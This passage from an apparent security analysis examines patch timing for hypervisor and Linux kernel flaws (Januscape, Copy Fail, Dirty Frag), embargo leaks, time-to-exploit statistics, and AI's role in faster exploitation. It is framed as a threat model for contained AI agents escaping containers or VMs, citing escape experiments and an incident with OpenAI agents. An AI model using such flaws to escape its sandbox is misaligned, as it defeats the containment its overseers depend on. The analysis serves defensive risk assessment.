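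Providers can now avoid many such restarts by live patching. They can also use live update or live migration. Live update replaces the whole hypervisor. The host briefly pauses its virtual machines, leaves their memory in place, starts the new hypervisor and resumes the machines. Live migration moves each virtual machine to another host. The provider copies the machine's memory while it keeps running, pauses it briefly to copy the last changes, and resumes it on the new host. The old host, now empty, can restart without interrupting anyone.

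Live migration requires spare machines. Suppose a provider has 1,000 busy hosts and 50 empty, patched ones. It can move the virtual machines off 50 busy hosts at a time, patch those hosts, and use them to receive the next batch. If each round takes three hours, it finishes all 1,000 in 20 rounds, or 60 hours. Virtual machines with directly attached hardware, such as a graphics processor, are much harder to move and may have to wait for an ordinary restart.

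Google Cloud says in its bulletin on Januscape that it had live-patched its hosts worldwide and had seen no evidence of attacks on customers. It told customers who run their own hypervisors to update once their operating-system vendor released the patch. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google had paid $250,000 for the flaw, so Google probably knew about it before the public did. On 7 August, Google Cloud announced that it had live-patched another flaw in the same part of KVM, probably Zapscape, without restarts or downtime. Both accounts of the patching are Google's own, and neither gives the date when the last host was patched.

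Providers have less of a head start with another company's hypervisor. Two days after Broadcom disclosed the March 2025 flaws, Google Cloud said the ESXi hosts it managed for customers were either patched or still being updated. Google was slower than Amazon was with Xen, but far faster than the owners of the servers Shadowserver counted.

### What early patching changes

If a provider finishes patching before a flaw is published, it has no unpatched hosts for an attacker to use an N-day exploit on, whether a thousand copies of a model take an hour or a month to write the exploit. The owner of a self-managed server usually gets the patch on the same day that attackers can start studying it. CybersecAsia reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in vCenter, the software that manages ESX hosts, five days after Broadcom patched it in July 2026, and that they reached 361 internet addresses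 in 47 countries.

Neither group is protected against a zero-day. Live patching can shorten exposure only after someone reports the flaw, and Zapscape was in KVM for six years before anyone reported it. If an attacker had found the virtual machine monitor flaw before Mythos Preview did, live patching would not have helped until someone reported it.

When a customer rents virtual machines, the provider patches its own hypervisor, but the customer must still patch the guest kernels, the container runtimes and any microVM software it runs inside the virtual machines.

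### Whether advance notice can survive AI search

An embargo works only while outsiders cannot find the flaw, and patching can give them clues. According to *Security policy ambiguities*, Xen Project's review of the XSA-108 embargo, members of the list could tell customers that an issue existed and give its number and publication date. Some providers also announced restarts, and the security team did not object. Six days before publication, Loden (2014) passed on a rumour in *AWS EC2 us-west-2 reboot* that XSA-108 was the cause of the reboot.

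In 2014 this was of little use to an attacker who couldn't spend weeks reading Xen's code. An attacker with many copies of a capable model could now search the code in parallel. If one copy would need 10,000 hours on average to find and exploit the flaw, and no copy could finish in under five hours, the first of a hundred independent copies would succeed after about 105 hours on average. That is less than the six days between the rumour and publication, though hosts were being patched throughout that time.

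The example assumes that the model can exploit the flaw, and a restart notice does not make that more likely. The attacker learns from the notice only that a serious flaw exists, which makes an expensive search more worthwhile. The hints that helped Opus 4.5 in the escape experiments were far more specific.

A clue about a flaw's location probably helps more. Januscape, Zapscape and the KVM flaw reported in March 2026 are all in the code that KVM uses to translate guests' memory addresses, and kernel developers fixed Januscape and Zapscape within five weeks of each other. One published flaw may have led researchers to the next, although Kim could have found both of his at the same time. A model that searches file by file, as Mythos Preview did, could easily start with the most recently changed code.

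Providers can patch in ways that give fewer clues about a flaw. After XSA-108, a proposal on the Xen Project's mailing list would have let them install fixes during an embargo only if nothing they did revealed the nature of the flaw. The project later announced that it had changed its rules to clarify when providers may do this. Live patching makes secrecy easier, because customers see no restart and cannot normally inspect the hypervisor. But it can't keep a flaw secret once developers put the fix in a public repository, as they did with Januscape 17 days before Kim's announcement.

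Short embargoes with silent patching therefore seem likely to keep working for large providers, while an embargo of several weeks gives other searchers time to find the same flaw. But shortening the embargo hurts everyone except those providers, because vendors need time to test a fix, as the late corrections to the 2025 runc patches showed.

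## Attacks in practice: when exploitation began relative to the patch

In spring 2026, working exploits for two Linux kernel flaws became public before most distributions had a fix ready, and attackers were using both within days. Averages across all known attacks also suggest that exploitation starts early relative to the patch, but they overstate the urgency of the typical flaw.

### Copy Fail

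Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets an ordinary user gain root privileges. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Theori found it partly with its own AI scanning tool, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the scan took an hour, which probably excludes human work before and after it.

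The flaw had been in Linux for eight or nine years. UCLA dates it to kernel version 4.14, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, dates it to 4.17.

Developers added the fix to the mainline kernel on 1 April. The flaw received its CVE number on 22 April, and Theori disclosed it with an exploit on 29 April. A day later, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) warned EU institutions that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel package. Tenable wrote that only some major distributions still lacked one, possibly because it was writing slightly later.

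An attacker who noticed the fix on 1 April therefore had four weeks to work on an exploit before Theori released one. For the first three of those weeks the flaw had no CVE number, so operators who follow the CVE catalogue had no entry to act on. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* reports frustration among Linux users that Theori had published too early. Waiting would have kept a finished exploit from less skilled attackers, but skilled ones could already work from the public fix.

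The Decoder reports that within days, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic. They first needed some other way onto each server, unlike an agent in a container, which already runs on one.

CERT/CC lists Linux-based containers among the affected systems. According to Borecraft (2026), Theori described its exploit as completely reliable and relevant across containers. This suggests that an agent could use the flaw to escape a container, though an exploit that gives an ordinary user root may need more work to reach the host from inside one.

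### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Hyunwoo Kim, who later published the three KVM escapes, reported Dirty Frag to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April, the day after Copy Fail became public. Dirty Frag combines two flaws to give an ordinary user root privileges. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Kim and the distributions agreed on a five-day embargo that was to end on 12 May.

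The embargo lasted only hours. On 7 May someone else published an exploit, and Kim released his own the same day after consulting the maintainers, The Record reports. No distribution had a patch ready, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the distributions hurrying to produce patches. Microsoft's Defender team confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

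The Decoder blames the broken embargo on people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But SiCk (2026) says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built his exploit from a fix a maintainer had already put in a public repository, which is much easier than finding the flaw independently. He also says he didn't know about the embargo. Another security developer had publicly noted that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* says SiCk broke the embargo, while The Record says the person who broke it is unknown.

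Kim dates the public fix to 5 May, so SiCk needed at most about two days. The embargo covered Kim's write-up, but anyone could study the fix for one of the two flaws.

| Event in 2026 | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag |
|---|---|---|
| Report to maintainers | 23 March | 30 April |
| Fix visible in public source code | 1 April | 5 May, for one of the two flaws |
| Exploit public | 29 April | 7 May |
| Time from visible fix to public exploit | 28 days | 2 days |
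| First reported attacks | Within days of publication | Within 24 hours of publication |

For hosts that depend on distribution packages, U(T), the unpatched share when the exploit first works, was at or near 100% in both cases. Operators could disable the part of the kernel that contained Copy Fail while they waited for a patched package. *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500), Second Linux Kernel LPE in a Week* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that this workaround did not stop Dirty Frag. It also classes Dirty Frag as a container escape, but it is one individual's guide and weaker evidence than a distribution's advisory.

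A third flaw, Fragnesia, was public by 13 May. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quotes two incompatible accounts of which kernels have it. Kim believes the Dirty Frag fix of 5 May accidentally introduced it, so it would have existed for only about nine days. Its finders claim it affects every version that Dirty Frag did. If Kim is right, operators who quickly installed the Dirty Frag fix exposed their hosts to Fragnesia, while those who had not yet installed it were not exposed. Neither account establishes whether Fragnesia works from inside a container.

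### A flaw found from a rumour

SiCk had a fix to read, but an open-source developer wrote in August 2026 that he had only heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about when his own AI agents found it and produced an exploit. He said he could have been using the exploit well before the public patch.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the account and a comment from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. Willison thinks discovery this fast looks incompatible with how open-source projects run embargoes, and that they need new processes. Schneier adds only that a rumour is now enough for an agent to find an exploit.

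Unlike the outsiders who heard the rumour about Xen in 2014, this developer knew the flaw's general subject. We can't tell from one success how often such a rumour is enough to find a flaw, and people whose agents found nothing are less likely to write about it. Still, this case makes long embargoes look riskier, especially when many people know what the flaw concerns.

### How the average attack can come before the patch

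Copy Fail and Dirty Frag made the news because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how soon attacks usually begin. The most widely quoted average comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates that the mean for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

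The mean delay can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch, two flaws ten days after it and one flaw 50 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, although no flaw was first exploited seven days before its patch. If the last flaw had been exploited after 200 days instead of 50, the mean would be plus eight days.

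The mean can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days or investigators get better at noticing them, even if nobody writes exploits from patches any faster.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of 2025 investigations, but its 2025 average may not come from them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* credits the average to Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks exploited flaws more widely, so it is unclear how many flaws the average covers.

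*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 exploited flaws, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were N-days. Mandiant reported a mean time-to-exploit of five days for 2023 after excluding 15 unusually slow cases. With those cases included, the mean was 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

Those two means are hard to reconcile with a sample of 138. The 15 slow cases would have to average about 390 days, yet only two of them took more than six months. If Mandiant averaged just the 41 N-days, the slow cases would average about 120 days, which is much more plausible. But an average of N-days alone can't be negative, so the 2023 figure would then measure something different from the later ones.

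The N-days matter most to an operator deciding how fast to patch. According to prog.world, attackers first used 5% of the 2023 N-days within a day of publication and 29% within a week. An operator who installed every patch within seven days would have fixed about 70% of them before the first known attack.

### The Zero Day Clock

Tom's Hardware reports that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same trend. It counts from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry, so its figures are not directly comparable with Mandiant's. For Copy Fail, the count could not have started until at least three weeks after the fix became visible.

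The table combines Mandiant's means, as Help Net Security, prog.world and Duo report them, with yearly figures from Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*. Mandiant's 44-day mean covers 2020 and early 2021, and its 32-day mean covers 2021 and 2022 together.

| Year of flaw | Mandiant mean (days) | Clock mean (days) | Clock median (days) | Flaws in the Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 830 | 771 | 273 |
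| 2020 | 44 | 487 | 231 | 359 |
| 2022 | 32 | 263 | 68 | 450 |
| 2023 | 5 | 127 | 5.3 | 505 |
| 2024 | −1 | 53 | 0.5 | 620 |
| 2025 | −7 | 21 | 0 | 483 |
| 2026 | – | 2.4 | 0 | 44 |

Both series count only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which the Clock puts at about 1.5% of all published flaws. The other 98.5% have no known attacks. A median of zero means that half of the exploited flaws were first attacked on or before the day of publication. The figures are a fair warning about flaws that attackers want to exploit, but they greatly overstate the danger of a typical flaw.

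Recent years also look faster because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. The Clock's figures date from an audit on 11 May 2026, when the oldest flaws of 2026 had been public for about 130 days, so no delay for that year could be longer than that. The median delay for 2018 was 771 days, which no flaw published after March 2024 could have reached by the audit.

If attackers had not sped up at all and had reached flaws at the same low rate every day, the delays on record for 2026 would average roughly 43 days, a third of 130. The actual mean was 2.4 days. The missing slow cases could therefore explain most of the fall from 830 days, but not the drop from about 43 days to 2.4.

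The Clock's early figures can overstate the delay before exploitation, because it often uses the date a flaw entered a catalogue of exploited flaws as the date of the first attack. The US government's catalogue opened only in November 2021, so a 2018 flaw that attackers used immediately could show a delay of three years or more. The Clock fills in some earlier dates from another database.

jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), by someone who works on the rival database VulnDB, argues that thin early data and unreliable publication dates account for more of the trend than any change in attackers. The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB counted 89. Part of the gap may come from the Clock's definition, which includes flaws exploited on the day of publication.

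The critic also complains that the Clock gives two definitions of an exploit, which still seems to be true. The audit guide requires a confirmed attack, but the Clock's method description also accepts published proof-of-concept code. The headline figure for 2026 also keeps changing. It was 1.6 days in March and 2.4 days at the May audit. By August it was minus 23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*.

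Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports a smaller change. The median time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Attackers seem to be getting faster, but estimates of how much faster vary widely between sources.

### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean came too early for AI to explain it. The mean had halved by 2022 and fell to five days for 2023, when language models were far worse at writing exploits than 2026 models. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

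Counts of exploited zero-days don't show an AI effect through 2025. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. If AI had made zero-days much easier to find and use, the count would probably have risen more, although these counts exclude undetected zero-days.

Most of the evidence for an effect is from 2026. Theori's tool helped find Copy Fail, and the developer's agents worked from a rumour. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that this used to take experienced people days. All three were defenders or researchers, but attackers can use the same methods.

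There is also one confirmed criminal case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes an AI-built exploit that let attackers bypass the two-factor login of a popular web-based administration tool. Google called it the first such case. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably hindered them. The vendor has since patched the flaw.

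Speed alone is poor evidence that someone used AI. SiCk needed no more than two days for Dirty Frag, and he describes reading the fix and recognising the flaw but mentions no AI tool. Attackers don't always use an exploit as soon as it is public. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found no consistent link in 2023 between the release of an exploit and the first attacks.

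AI probably had little to do with the trend up to 2025 but may be speeding it up in 2026. The Clock's 44 cases for 2026 are too few and too recent to measure any such effect.

Apart from incidents such as the one involving OpenAI's agents in July, the attackers in these records were people using tools, and most had to break in from outside. According to Help Net Security, the three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most in 2025 were all in internet-facing business servers. A contained agent needs a different kind of flaw, such as Copy Fail, and there are only a few dated cases of those and no average.
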